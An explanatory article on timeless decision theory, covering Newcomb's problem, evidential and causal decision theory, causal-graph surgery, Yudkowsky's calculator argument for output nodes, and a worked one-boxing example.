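# Timeless decision theory: what it prescribes and whether it is a fully specified algorithm

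## Background: Newcomb's problem, two rival decision theories and causal graphs

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed on an internet forum in 2009 and described at length in 2010. An agent that follows TDT chooses as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it carries out, everywhere that computation runs. People who know the theory well disagree about whether it is precise enough to follow.

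A decision theory, in the philosopher's sense, is a rule for choosing an act based on an agent's beliefs and desires. The main theories prescribe the same act for most decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella or insure a house, but they differ on Newcomblike problems, in which the agent's choice correlates with something that the choice does not cause. Yudkowsky developed TDT because he thought that each of the two established theories gave the wrong answer to some of these problems.

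### Newcomb's problem

Newcomblike problems are named after one that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) starts from this problem. A Predictor with an excellent record of foreseeing people's choices puts two boxes in front of the agent. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The Predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this except what the prediction was.

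| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and the agent's choice can't change them. In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. A friend who could see into the opaque box would want the agent to take both, whether or not the money was there.

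The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, starts from which agents end up rich and then tries to work out how to do it systematically. Defenders of two-boxing answer that the Predictor has chosen to reward people disposed to choose badly, and that a sensible person facing an empty box never had a chance at the million. Nozick noticed that nearly everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly on which answer it was. Philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey of the profession, in which 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

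### Expected utility and evidential decision theory

Both camps can claim to be maximising expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how probable it is if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o, if a)

Here *a* is an act, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is how much the agent values an outcome, and Σ means adding up the products. The two theories disagree only about what "if" means.

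Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each outcome would be on learning, as a piece of news, that it had performed the act, and picks the act that would be the best news:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, and utility equals dollars. Given that an agent one-boxes, the million is 99% likely to be there, so the expected utility of one-boxing under EDT is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent two-boxes, the million is 1% likely to be there, so the expected utility of two-boxing is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and at these payoffs would do so for any accuracy above 50.05%.

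The usual objection to EDT is that an act can be evidence of a bad outcome without causing it. Explaining how this can happen requires a way to represent what causes what.

### Causal graphs, surgery and causal decision theory

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Behind the diagram stands a table of probabilities (or an equation) for every node, which says how the node depends on the nodes with arrows into it. Yudkowsky has an example about a gene, grapes and spontaneous combustion, and an adapted version of it needs only three nodes:

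eats grapes ← gene → bursts into flames

The gene gives its carriers a taste for grapes and also, now and then, sets them on fire. Grapes themselves are harmless, so no arrow joins grapes and fire. Some made-up numbers: half the population carries the gene, 90% of carriers eat grapes and 10% of non-carriers do, and a carrier has a 20% chance of bursting into flames while nobody else has any. Then 18% of grape-eaters catch fire, against 2% of people who leave grapes alone. An EDT agent that has no idea of its own genes will see that news of eating grapes is terrible news, and will go without. But going without protects nobody. (EDT's defenders reply that an agent that feels its own craving for grapes has had the bad news already, so that actually eating them adds nothing to it.)

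Surgery on a causal graph separates what an action causes from what it is evidence for. One sets a node to a value by hand, deletes the arrows that come into it, leaves the rest of the graph alone, and recomputes only what lies downstream. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose account of causality Yudkowsky relies on, writes do(x) for setting a variable to x in this way. Setting "eats grapes" to yes or no by surgery deletes the arrow from the gene. Eating is then no longer evidence about the gene, whose probability stays at one half, and the chance of fire is 10% in either case.

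Causal decision theory (CDT) puts this probability into the formula:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | do(a))

The two theories use the same utilities, outcomes and arithmetic, and differ in one term. CDT seems sensible in the grapes example because the agent eats the grapes if it likes them.

In Newcomb's problem, the same operation leads to two-boxing. In the causal graph, the agent's character is a node with one arrow to the agent's choice and another to the Predictor's forecast, which determines the contents of the opaque box. Surgery on the choice cuts the arrow from the character, so the choice is no longer connected to the forecast. The probability *p* that the agent gives to a full box is therefore the same for both acts. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value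 of *p*.

Surgery doesn't by itself determine *p*. In Yudkowsky's table for CDT, the opaque box is empty whichever act the agent performs, so the comparison is $0 against $1,000. That fits an agent that foresees its own two-boxing. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a two-boxer that uses the base rate instead. If half of all the boxes so far held the million, this agent expects $501,000 from taking both, and then collects about $1,000. Yudkowsky counts this as a fault in surgery on acts, separate from the question of who is rational, because the agent's forecast of its own winnings is badly wrong. A defender of CDT can correct the forecast by letting the agent treat its own leanings as evidence about the box. The agent still takes both boxes, since the extra $1,000 doesn't depend on *p*.

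CDT doesn't need graphs at all. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes it as

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a maximally complete statement of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. In Newcomb's problem two such hypotheses are enough, "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", and the sum comes out as before. Surgery on a graph is one way among several of making CDT exact. It is the one that matters here, because TDT takes it over and changes what the agent performs it on.

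Causal graphs also have a rule about independence. Among carriers of the gene, 20% catch fire whether or not they eat grapes, and among non-carriers nobody does. Someone who already knows whether a person has the gene therefore learns nothing about that person's risk of fire from watching them eat grapes. The gene is said to "screen off" eating grapes from catching fire. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the general rule that two nodes should be independent if one has observed all their ancestors (their causes, the causes of those causes, and so on back) and none of their common descendants. The rule excludes common descendants because observing a shared effect can create a correlation. For example, even if rain and a garden sprinkler are unrelated, someone who has seen that the grass is wet has less reason to think it rained after finding the sprinkler on.

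The rule can also test the graph. If two things stay correlated after we observe all their supposed causes, the graph is missing a node. Yudkowsky's argument for TDT starts from such a case, and he adds a node for the unknown output of a computation.

### Algorithms and computations

"Computation" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in everyday use. An algorithm is a general procedure, such as long multiplication, whose output depends on its inputs. A computation is an algorithm with all its inputs and parameters fixed, so it has exactly one output. For example, long multiplication applied to 17 and 23 is a computation, and its output is 391. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "fully specified computation" to stress that no input or parameter is left open.

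An agent's algorithm is its general way of making decisions. Its computation is that algorithm applied to a particular problem, with particular memories and preferences. Two robots with identical software but different memories run the same algorithm but different computations, so they may well decide differently. If they also have the same memories and face the same problem, they run one computation in two places and can't decide differently unless one of them malfunctions.

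Treating a decision as the output of a computation raises two difficulties. First, an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know what its computation will return, even if it has its own source code, just as most people don't know 17 × 23 at a glance although the digits determine the answer. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty. Second, to compare its options, the agent has to consider what would follow if the computation returned something that it may be mathematically impossible for it to return. A claim about what would follow in such a case is called a logical counterfactual. There is no agreed method for saying what would have happened if 17 × 23 had been 392, though it is easy to say what would have happened if the sprinkler had been off. Much of the argument about TDT concerns the lack of such a method.

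### Where the theory came from

People discussed timeless decision theory (TDT) on the forum LessWrong before Yudkowsky had published an explanation of it. His post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), which appeared there on 20 July, listed open problems for the still unexplained theory. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) followed on 13 August. Dai wrote that he saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon and had decided to put together an alternative from ideas circulating on the forum. One reader commented that he couldn't see how anyone was supposed to make sense of all the references to TDT while the material remained unpublished.

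*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* followed six days after Dai's post, partly in answer to Dai's question about why Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky described his post as a list of starting ideas from which a reader with the right background could rebuild the theory, and said a proper explanation would probably take a small book. The 2010 paper is roughly that book, and its abstract presents TDT as a simple extension of causal decision networks that leads an agent to one-box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

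TDT has two close relatives. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's post, the agent picks the policy that is best as judged before it takes any observation into account. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT) as the successor to TDT. FDT keeps TDT's kind of counterfactual and, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Timeless Decision Theory* (2025), leaves open whether the agent should update on its observations first. Most academic criticism targets FDT, and only some of it applies to TDT.

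### What "fully specified" would mean

A fully specified algorithm is a procedure that returns an answer for every input of a stated kind without further judgement by its user. Long division is an example, since it works for any two whole numbers as long as the divisor isn't zero, but a recipe that ends with "season to taste" isn't, because it leaves a judgement to the cook. This differs from Yudkowsky's fully specified computation, where the inputs are already filled in. A decision theory has to apply to new problems, so its inputs can't all be filled in beforehand.

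Whether a decision theory is fully specified depends on what kind of inputs it is allowed to take as given. Given a list of acts, a utility for each outcome and a complete probability distribution over acts and outcomes, EDT requires only multiplication and addition (with some convention for ties, and for acts to which the agent gives probability zero). EDT doesn't include a method for arriving at the probabilities, but people don't generally consider it unfinished for that reason. CDT also needs a causal graph, or Joyce's dependency hypotheses with a probability for each. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* complains that in classical CDT the whole set of counterfactual probabilities arrives like "mana from heaven", and claims that TDT is an improvement because it at least computes them from a graph.

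The same standard applies to TDT. If its input is a finished graph, with nodes for the relevant computations and all the right arrows, the rest may well be as mechanical as it is for CDT. If its input is an English story about a Predictor and two boxes, or the source code of the agent and its surroundings, someone or something has to produce the graph first. Yudkowsky recognized this in 2009, writing that the story in a philosophical puzzle implicitly supplies the causal structure, and that working out the causal structure of the real world is as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence. He also conceded that TDT had "visible incompletenesses" in how to generate graphs containing computations that depend on other computations, or that reason about them without running them. Whether TDT counts as a fully specified algorithm can therefore depend on whether the graph is part of its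 input.

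## Drawing the problem: a node for the result of the agent's own computation

A TDT agent starts by drawing a causal graph of its problem, as a CDT agent might. The TDT graph has at least one extra node, which stands for the unknown result of a computation, and the agent represents its own decision by such a node. Yudkowsky first argues for the extra node using an example that involves no decision.

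### The two calculators

Two calculators are about to compute 678 × 987. An observer knows their complete physical state, including which keys have been pressed, and is certain that both will work properly. The observer hasn't done the multiplication, but knows that the answer is either 669186 or 669168 and considers these equally likely. What probability should the observer assign to both displays showing 669186?

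In an ordinary causal graph, each display depends on the initial state of its own calculator. The calculators may share earlier causes, such as a factory or the person who pressed the keys, but the observer already knows everything about the initial states that these could have affected. The observer also hasn't seen any common effect of the two displays. The displays should therefore be independent, by the independence rule for causal graphs (the Markov condition). Each has a 50% chance of showing 669186, so the chance that both do is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

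Anyone asked to bet on it would say 50%, because two working calculators don't give different answers to the same multiplication.

| Left display | Right display | Ordinary graph | Sensible bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |

Yudkowsky uses bets to show how the mistake loses money. With made-up stakes, suppose a ticket pays $100 if both displays show 669186. An observer who trusts the ordinary graph values it at $25 and will sell it for $30. By the sensible bettor's probabilities it is worth $50, so the seller loses $20 on average. A second ticket pays $100 if the displays differ. The ordinary graph makes this 50% likely, so the same observer will pay $40 for a ticket that can never win. Whoever sells it is certain to make $40, even without knowing the product.

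Seeing one of the displays doesn't help this observer. If the left one shows 669186, the observer, who treats the displays as independent, still gives the right one a 50% chance of showing 669168. The observer would then sell for $60 a ticket that is certain to pay $100.

### Why the ordinary graph fails

Distant objects can be correlated without any signal travelling between them. If someone on Earth rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus in sealed envelopes, then opening the Mars envelope reveals what is in the Venus one. The roll is a common cause that the recipients haven't observed, and a causal graph represents it with an ordinary node. Anyone who saw the roll would learn nothing more from opening an envelope.

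*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a calculator on each of the same two planets, both computing 123 × 456, with no unseen roll. The observer knows the exact initial conditions of both machines. She still concludes, when she learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, that the Venus calculator shows it too.

Pearl's account of causality has no obvious place for logical uncertainty. It treats a causal graph as a set of deterministic functions, which calculate each variable from its causes, together with unknown and uncorrelated background factors. The roll is such a factor in the envelope case, but in the calculator case the observer knows all the inputs and functions, so the only uncertainty left is logical.

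An observer with unlimited computing power would be certain that both displays will show 669186, and would see no problem with the ordinary graph. The argument therefore applies only to reasoners who haven't drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, which includes all real reasoners and so any agent in the middle of a decision.

### Adding the output node

One could repair the graph by drawing an arrow from the left display to the right one. This gets all the bets above right. But it also implies that tampering with the left display, say by rewiring it to show 111111, could change what appears on the right, which is false. A hidden physical cause won't do either, because the observer has already inspected everything physical that could matter. Yudkowsky's repair is to add a common parent that isn't a physical event:

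left display ← result of 678 × 987 → right display

This parent is the output node. If L is the result of the multiplication, and C₁ and C₂ are the two displays, then

P(C₁, C₂) = Σ P(L) × P(C₁ | L) × P(C₂ | L)

where the sum runs over the possible values of L. The chance that both displays show 669186 is now 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 50%. The chance that they differ is zero. The displays are still independent given L, so the graph satisfies the Markov condition again, and rewiring one display has no effect on the other.

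No arrow runs into the output node because nothing that happens in the world could make 678 × 987 come out differently. But physical events do affect which computation a machine carries out. If someone presses the plus key on one calculator, its display then depends on a node for 678 + 987 instead of the node for 678 × 987.

The output node also behaves like an ordinary hidden cause when the evidence is noisy. *Ingredients* describes three calculators with a small random fault in their transistors, of which two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. Suppose that one of these answers is correct, that both were equally likely at first, and that each calculator independently shows the correct answer 90% of the time. The evidence then favours 56,088 by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or nine to one, so its probability rises to 90%. A fourth calculator of the same make should show 56,088 with a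 probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A doctor would reason in the same way from three patients' symptoms to a common infection, and then to the symptoms a fourth patient is likely to have.

The output node represents something the observer doesn't know, and including it is justified because it gives the right bets. It doesn't imply that computations exist apart from physics. Each calculator reaches its answer through its own transistors, and a complete physical description of it would leave nothing out. *Ingredients* calls these computations "Platonic", but Yudkowsky says in the paper that he doesn't mean that a realm of mathematical objects acts on machines.

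### The agent's decision as an output node

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, with the agent and the Predictor in place of the calculators. In the ordinary graph, the character of Yudkowsky's agent, Andy, is a common cause of his choice and the Predictor's forecast. This graph is adequate as long as nobody knows exactly what Andy's character is. But suppose that an onlooker has a complete description of Andy, including his memories and way of deciding, knows that the Predictor works from the same description, and hasn't worked out what Andy will do. The character node is now observed, so by the Markov condition the forecast and the choice should be independent. An onlooker who considered one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely would then expect the Predictor to be right only half the time, despite its excellent record.

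So the graph needs an output node for Andy's decision computation. A version of Newcomb's problem drawn along Yudkowsky's lines has six nodes:

| Node | Possible values | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Andy's earlier state | his memories, preferences and way of deciding | earlier history, left out here |
| Output of Andy's computation | "one box" or "both boxes" | nothing |
| Predictor's forecast | one box or both boxes | earlier state; output |
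| Contents of the opaque box | $1,000,000 or nothing | forecast |
| Andy's physical act | takes one box or both | earlier state; output |
| Payoff | an amount of money | contents; physical act |

Andy's earlier state remains in the graph because it determines which computation he and the Predictor carry out. The output node stands for what that computation returns. If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, the forecast's probability table gives a 99% chance of a "one box" forecast when the output is "one box", and likewise for "both boxes". The onlooker who knows everything about Andy except his decision now correctly expects the forecast to match the act 99% of the time.

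*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky posted the day after *Ingredients*, describes both Andy's act and the Predictor's earlier action as "logical-causal descendants" of the computation. The forecast comes before the act and neither causes the other, so no arrow runs backwards in time. The simplest case is a Predictor that runs an exact simulation of Andy, because the two are then like two calculators doing the same sum. A Predictor that uses a rougher method needs some weaker connection to the node, and the calculator example is little help in deciding how to draw it.

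So far the graph only describes the situation, and a bookmaker with no interest in decision theory would have reason to use it. TDT adds that Andy should identify his choice with the output node instead of the physical act. LessWrong's wiki entry lists these as separate steps, in which TDT first adds nodes for abstract computations to a causal network and then treats the decision as the computation underlying the agent's decision process.

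The second step doesn't follow from the first. A defender of CDT can accept everything about the calculators, draw the six-node graph, and still perform surgery on the physical act. The act then has no connection to the forecast, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 as before. The calculator example shows that someone who ignores the output node will lose bets about what Andy and the Predictor do, but not that Andy should deliberate as if he were setting that node. Yudkowsky openly justifies the second step on the grounds that agents who take it end up richer. *Ingredients* describes counterfactuals as constructs that nobody observes and that one may construe in whatever way "generates a winning decision theory". Someone who thinks that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people will not accept that justification.

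Andy must also be able to refer to his own computation while carrying it out. If he had to run the whole computation to fill in the node, he would have to run it again inside that run, and so on without end. He avoids this by treating the node as a result he doesn't yet know and considering each possible value in turn. *Ingredients* proposes writing "this computation" into the formula with a "Gödelian diagonal", a technique from mathematical logic that lets a formula or program refer to itself.

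The graph also assumes that Andy knows the starting state of the computation, including what he wants. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* acknowledges that the theory as formulated already excludes an agent that cannot observe its own utility function. This condition is hard for people to meet, because they often learn what they want by seeing what they do.

### Whether the argument requires this node

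To give the right odds for the bets, a model must represent the two displays as agreeing. An output node does this, but so would a table of joint probabilities with 50% in two cells and zero in the others. The arrow from one display to the other also gives the right odds, and it fails only when someone tampers with a display. The output node is better because it is compact (one node is enough for a thousand calculators as well as for two) and gives the right answer about tampering.

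Part of the evidence that a gene causes a disease is what happens when someone alters the gene. The output node can't be tested this way, because nobody can alter the product of 678 and 987 to see what the calculators display. The calculators therefore support using the output node to pass on evidence, while TDT mainly uses it for surgery. *Ingredients* is suitably cautious in saying that a probability distribution with logical uncertainty in it "appears to need cause-like nodes".

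Wei Dai's proposal keeps the correlation without a graph. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is a program S that receives an input X and must return an output Y. The world is another program, or a collection of possible ones, that calls S. The agent considers what would happen if S returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S on X would receive Y. The choice of Y would also have consequences for programs that call a different subroutine whose output is always the same as S's. Dai calls these logical consequences. In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls S once for the agent's act and once, directly or through an equivalent subroutine, for the forecast, so assuming that S returns "one box" determines both.

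Dai suggested that Yudkowsky's proposal was a "causal" version of TDT and his own an "evidential" one. Dai's agent provisionally adopts a statement about its own output as an axiom, recomputes its logical uncertainties, and calculates the resulting expected utility. This is close to conditioning on news, as in EDT, except that the news is about what a program returns. Dai thought his version looked simpler and asked what advantage the causal version's added complexity provided.

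Yudkowsky's answer drew on a puzzle from Gary Drescher. Suppose an agent can choose between an action worth 6 and an action worth 7, and knows that it always picks the best action available. It considers the action worth 6 and reasons, "If I choose this, it must be worth at least 7, because I would never pass up 7 for less." This inference would be reasonable if the agent had lost its memory and a trustworthy witness told it that it had chosen that action. It should then suspect that the action was worth more than it now remembers. But an agent that reasons this way while deliberating can't compare its options. Surgery prevents the inference because the assumed output affects only what lies downstream of the output node, not the agent's reasons for choosing.

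Dai replied that his algorithm doesn't make the inference. To evaluate the first action, it replaces S in the world program with "return the first action", runs the result and gets 6. This seems right when the world program calls S by name. It is less clear what to do when the program contains something merely equivalent to S, because somebody has to specify which equivalences still hold after the substitution and which conclusions the agent may draw from them. Dai assigns this work to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but doesn't specify how it works.

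Yudkowsky regarded TDT as splitting that subroutine into two parts. One part invents a causal graph, and he admitted that he couldn't explain how. The other works out what follows in the graph from a given output, which Pearl had already explained. On this view, the graph leaves less unexplained but doesn't remove the gap entirely. Yudkowsky also accepted that someone might find a similar formalism for logical uncertainty that doesn't involve causation, and said this would be very interesting. So even he didn't think the calculators ruled out the alternatives. He and Dai continued to differ. According to the wiki entry, Dai declined to co-author the 2017 paper on functional decision theory (FDT) because it stayed so close to CDT, whereas he meant updateless decision theory to be much closer to EDT.

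The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests another alternative in a discussion of FDT. An FDT agent supposes that its decision function returns a certain act, and for every act but one this supposition is mathematically false. Schwarz doesn't see why the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses that act in this problem, which might be true of one agent and false of another. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out only by assuming, without giving a reason, that the agent is certain it follows FDT and stays certain under every supposition.

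The objection also applies to TDT, since its output node ranges over results that the computation may be unable to return. The calculator example partly answers it. The observer has inspected both calculators and knows exactly what kind of machine they are, so uncertainty about their kind cannot account for the correlation between their results. Schwarz's supposition faces the same difficulty if an agent knows its own source code and holds that knowledge fixed. But for an agent with only a rough idea of how it decides, which includes every human being, an ordinary node for the kind of agent it is might work just as well as an output node. Yudkowsky's example therefore supports output nodes more strongly for agents that can read their own programs than for people.

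### Probabilities for the results of computations

The observer in Yudkowsky's example has two candidate products and is given no reason to prefer either, so assigns each 50%. The observer could do better by checking the last digit. The last digits of 678 and 987 are 8 and 7, and 8 × 7 = 56, so the product must end in 6. This rules out 669168 without any new information about the calculators. The 50% was reasonable only for someone who hadn't thought of checking the last digit.

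Standard probability theory doesn't allow such a figure. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so the only coherent probability for "678 × 987 = 669186" is 100%, however little arithmetic the reasoner has done. A theory of logical uncertainty would have to specify what probabilities are reasonable after a given amount of thinking and how further thinking should change them. Yudkowsky doesn't provide one. He uses "ask a human mathematician" as a stand-in for a method of assigning probabilities to the possible results of a computation. Dai likewise calls handling logical uncertainty an open problem, and regards even the use of expected utility for it as a placeholder.

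This gap matters less for the agent's own output node than for the other computations in the graph. An agent that sets its output node by surgery doesn't use a prior probability for it, so Andy needs no opinion about how likely he is to one-box. But suppose the Predictor adds a third box that contains $10,000 if the trillionth decimal digit of π is even, and charges Andy $4,000 to open it. Whether he should pay depends on the probability that the digit is even, which neither the graph nor surgery supplies. Most people would say 50% and pay. Yudkowsky's mathematician would presumably agree, but Andy would have to consult the mathematician again for a less familiar computation.

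## Computing the counterfactuals and choosing: Newcomb's problem worked through

Once the output node is in the graph, a TDT agent works out what it could expect to receive for each result that its computation might return, and it returns the best one. Yudkowsky put the same formula for this into two posts of August 2009, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. In slightly tidier notation, the agent chooses

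argmax over A of Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | one of the available acts, such as "one box" |
| O | a possible outcome, such as leaving with $1,000 |
| U(O) | how much the agent values that outcome |
| Σ | add up over all the outcomes |
| argmax over A | the act for which the sum is largest |
| this computation | the calculation that the agent is carrying out at that moment, with its inputs filled in |
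| □→ | "if the first thing were so, the second would be" |
| rest of universe | what the agent takes as given about everything else |

The boxed arrow is a standard symbol for a counterfactual in philosophical logic. Yudkowsky uses P(X = x □→ Y \| Z) to mean the probability of Y, given Z, after setting node X to x by surgery on the causal graph. Reading the arrow as ordinary conditional probability would turn the formula into something close to EDT, because the agent would then be asking how likely each outcome is on learning that its computation yields A.

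"Rest of universe" covers only what isn't downstream of the output node. This follows from *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, which explains that an agent that already knows something about the consequences of its output should recompute what they would have been under a different output. If the phrase covered everything outside the computation, it would include the contents of the opaque box, and no choice could then make a difference to them.

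If L is the output node and s is the known starting state of the computation, the formula looks much like the earlier ones for EDT and CDT:

TDT: EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | do(L = a), s)

CDT uses do(a) instead, where *a* is the physical act. One computation can run in several places, so intervening on its output can change several physical events at once, some of them in the past.

Gary Drescher, whose comment had prompted the second post, suggested an equivalent description of the theory, in which CDT and TDT suppose the same physical act but differ about what would follow from it. Supposing "if-causally" that Andy takes one box changes only what is downstream of that bodily movement, while supposing it "if-timelessly" changes everything downstream of his computation, wherever something at least approximately carries that computation out. Drescher added that the arithmetic is the same unless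 he had misunderstood TDT, but Andy no longer has to think of himself as an abstract computation that exists in several places.

### The steps in order

Given a finished graph, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. Condition on the known starting state of the computation. The agent enters what it knows about its own memories, preferences and way of deciding, and updates the rest of the graph in the ordinary way.
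2. Take one possible output and set the output node to it by surgery, deleting any arrows that run into the node.
3. Recompute everything downstream from the graph's probability tables, including anything there that the agent thought it already knew. Leave everything else as it was after step 1.
4. Multiply the utility of each outcome by its new probability and add up the products.
5. Go back to the graph as it stood after step 1 and do the same for each of the other outputs.
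6. Return the output with the highest total.

Step 1 is needed because choices are normally evidence about the chooser. Someone who watches a stranger choose may learn about the stranger's tastes, upbringing or genes. An agent that already knows the starting state of its own computation learns nothing of this kind from its choice, because outside influences can affect the choice only through that state. It can therefore cut the output node off from the past without losing evidence. *Ingredients* presents this as a repair to Pearl's version of surgery, in which agents have to pretend that their actions are separate from the rest of the universe.

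After step 1, only the formula is left to determine the output, and the agent can't run the formula inside itself without an endless regress. Yudkowsky suggests that this is why decisions require surgery.

Step 3 works only if no chain of arrows leads from the output node back to itself, which is a normal requirement for causal graphs. Yudkowsky claimed that with a correctly drawn graph, the formula gives winning answers to 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature. He named only a few of them, so readers can't check the figure, which mainly expresses his confidence.

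### Why the agent leaves the node's parents alone

Step 2 cuts any arrows into the output node. The six-node graph for Newcomb's problem has none, but a more detailed graph could, because the result of a computation follows mathematically from other facts, such as how much each act is worth, and those facts could have their own nodes. Whether or not the graph includes these nodes, the agent must not reason backwards from a supposed output to the facts that would have produced it.

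Drescher's puzzle about the acts worth 6 and 7, which he labels A6 and A7, shows what goes wrong otherwise. The agent supposes that it chooses A6, remembers that it would never pass up A7 for less, and concludes that A6 is worth at least 7. But A6 is worth 6. Every step is valid, and the contradiction arises because the agent has supposed something that its own knowledge rules out. In classical logic anything at all follows from a contradiction, so the agent could go on to prove that A6 is worth a million, or nothing. Its comparison of the acts would then be useless. (Programs that choose by searching for proofs run into a version of this trouble.)

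The word "if" has two readings here, and both occur in ordinary speech. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then somebody else did, because we know somebody shot him. It doesn't follow that if Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, somebody else *would have*. The first conditional is about what to believe on learning that Oswald didn't do it, and the second is about what would have happened if he hadn't. Yudkowsky's post makes the same distinction about the two acts. If the agent "if-evidentially" chose A6, then A6 was the better act. If it "if-counterfactually" chooses A6, then A6 is still worth 6 and the agent has chosen badly.

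Surgery gives the second reading. The agent receives 6 if the output node is set to A6 and 7 if it is set to A7, so it returns A7.

The agent still has to draw some conclusions from the supposed output. If a second agent is running the same computation, it also performs A6 under the first supposition, because its act is downstream of the same node. Newcomb's problem depends on this kind of inference. So the agent needs a rule that lets it reason from the output to its effects but not to its grounds, and the directions of the arrows provide one. This is Yudkowsky's stated reason for building TDT on causality.

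Drescher agreed that TDT avoids the mistake. He said he had only wanted a simple way to show that anyone who reasons about what would happen has to specify what to hold fixed. The arrows do specify this, if they point the right way. In the example they obviously run from the values to the output, because the agent calculates the output from the values. The direction would be much harder to determine for two mathematical facts with no such order of calculation, since nobody can alter one of them to see whether the other changes.

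### A Predictor with a perfect simulation

Newcomb's problem is simplest for a TDT agent when the Predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's computation. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky calls the agent Andy, the copy AndySim, and the node for the computation's output AndyPlatonic. One arrow runs from AndyPlatonic to Andy's physical act and another to AndySim's choice, which determines what the Predictor puts in the opaque box. Andy conditions on his starting state and then sets AndyPlatonic to each of its two values in turn.

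| Node | Output set to "one box" | Output set to "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Andy's starting state | as known | as known |
| AndySim's choice | one box | both boxes |
| Contents of the opaque box | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Andy's physical act | takes one box | takes both boxes |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Every probability here is 0 or 1, so the payoffs are also the expected utilities. "One box" is better by $999,000, so Andy returns it. Only two of the original problem's four payoffs appear in the calculation, because the other two, $1,001,000 and $0, would require Andy and AndySim to choose differently from each other. Andy also correctly predicts that he will win $1,000,000.

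*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* addresses the criticism that letting AndySim's choice change along with Andy's assumes the favoured answer, since the result follows at once. Yudkowsky replies first with the two calculators, whose displays need a common parent even though nobody is making a decision. He then argues that the story of Newcomb's problem leaves little freedom in drawing the graph. It specifies that the contents of the box correlate with the choice, that the Predictor acted in the past and doesn't influence the agent directly, and that no other property of the agent accounts for the correlation, even for someone who has inspected the agent's source code. He thinks these facts amount to an instruction to draw both events as descendants of the output node, and he invites anyone who disagrees to produce another causal graph that fits them.

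That is a reasonable defence of the arrows, but it leaves open whether Andy should perform surgery on the output node or the physical act.

### Impossible worlds, known and unknown

If Andy's computation returns "one box", a world in which it returns "both boxes" is as impossible as one in which 678 × 987 is 669168. Yet the procedure requires Andy to consider what he would receive if it returned "both boxes".

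Yudkowsky accepts this. He claims that an agent has to imagine worlds that are logically impossible, but not worlds it knows to be impossible. While Andy is deliberating, he doesn't know which of the two outputs is impossible, just as the observer of the calculators didn't know which of the two products was wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledges the oddity in his three-sentence summary of TDT in *Ingredients*, which refers to uncertainty over "(impossible) possible worlds".

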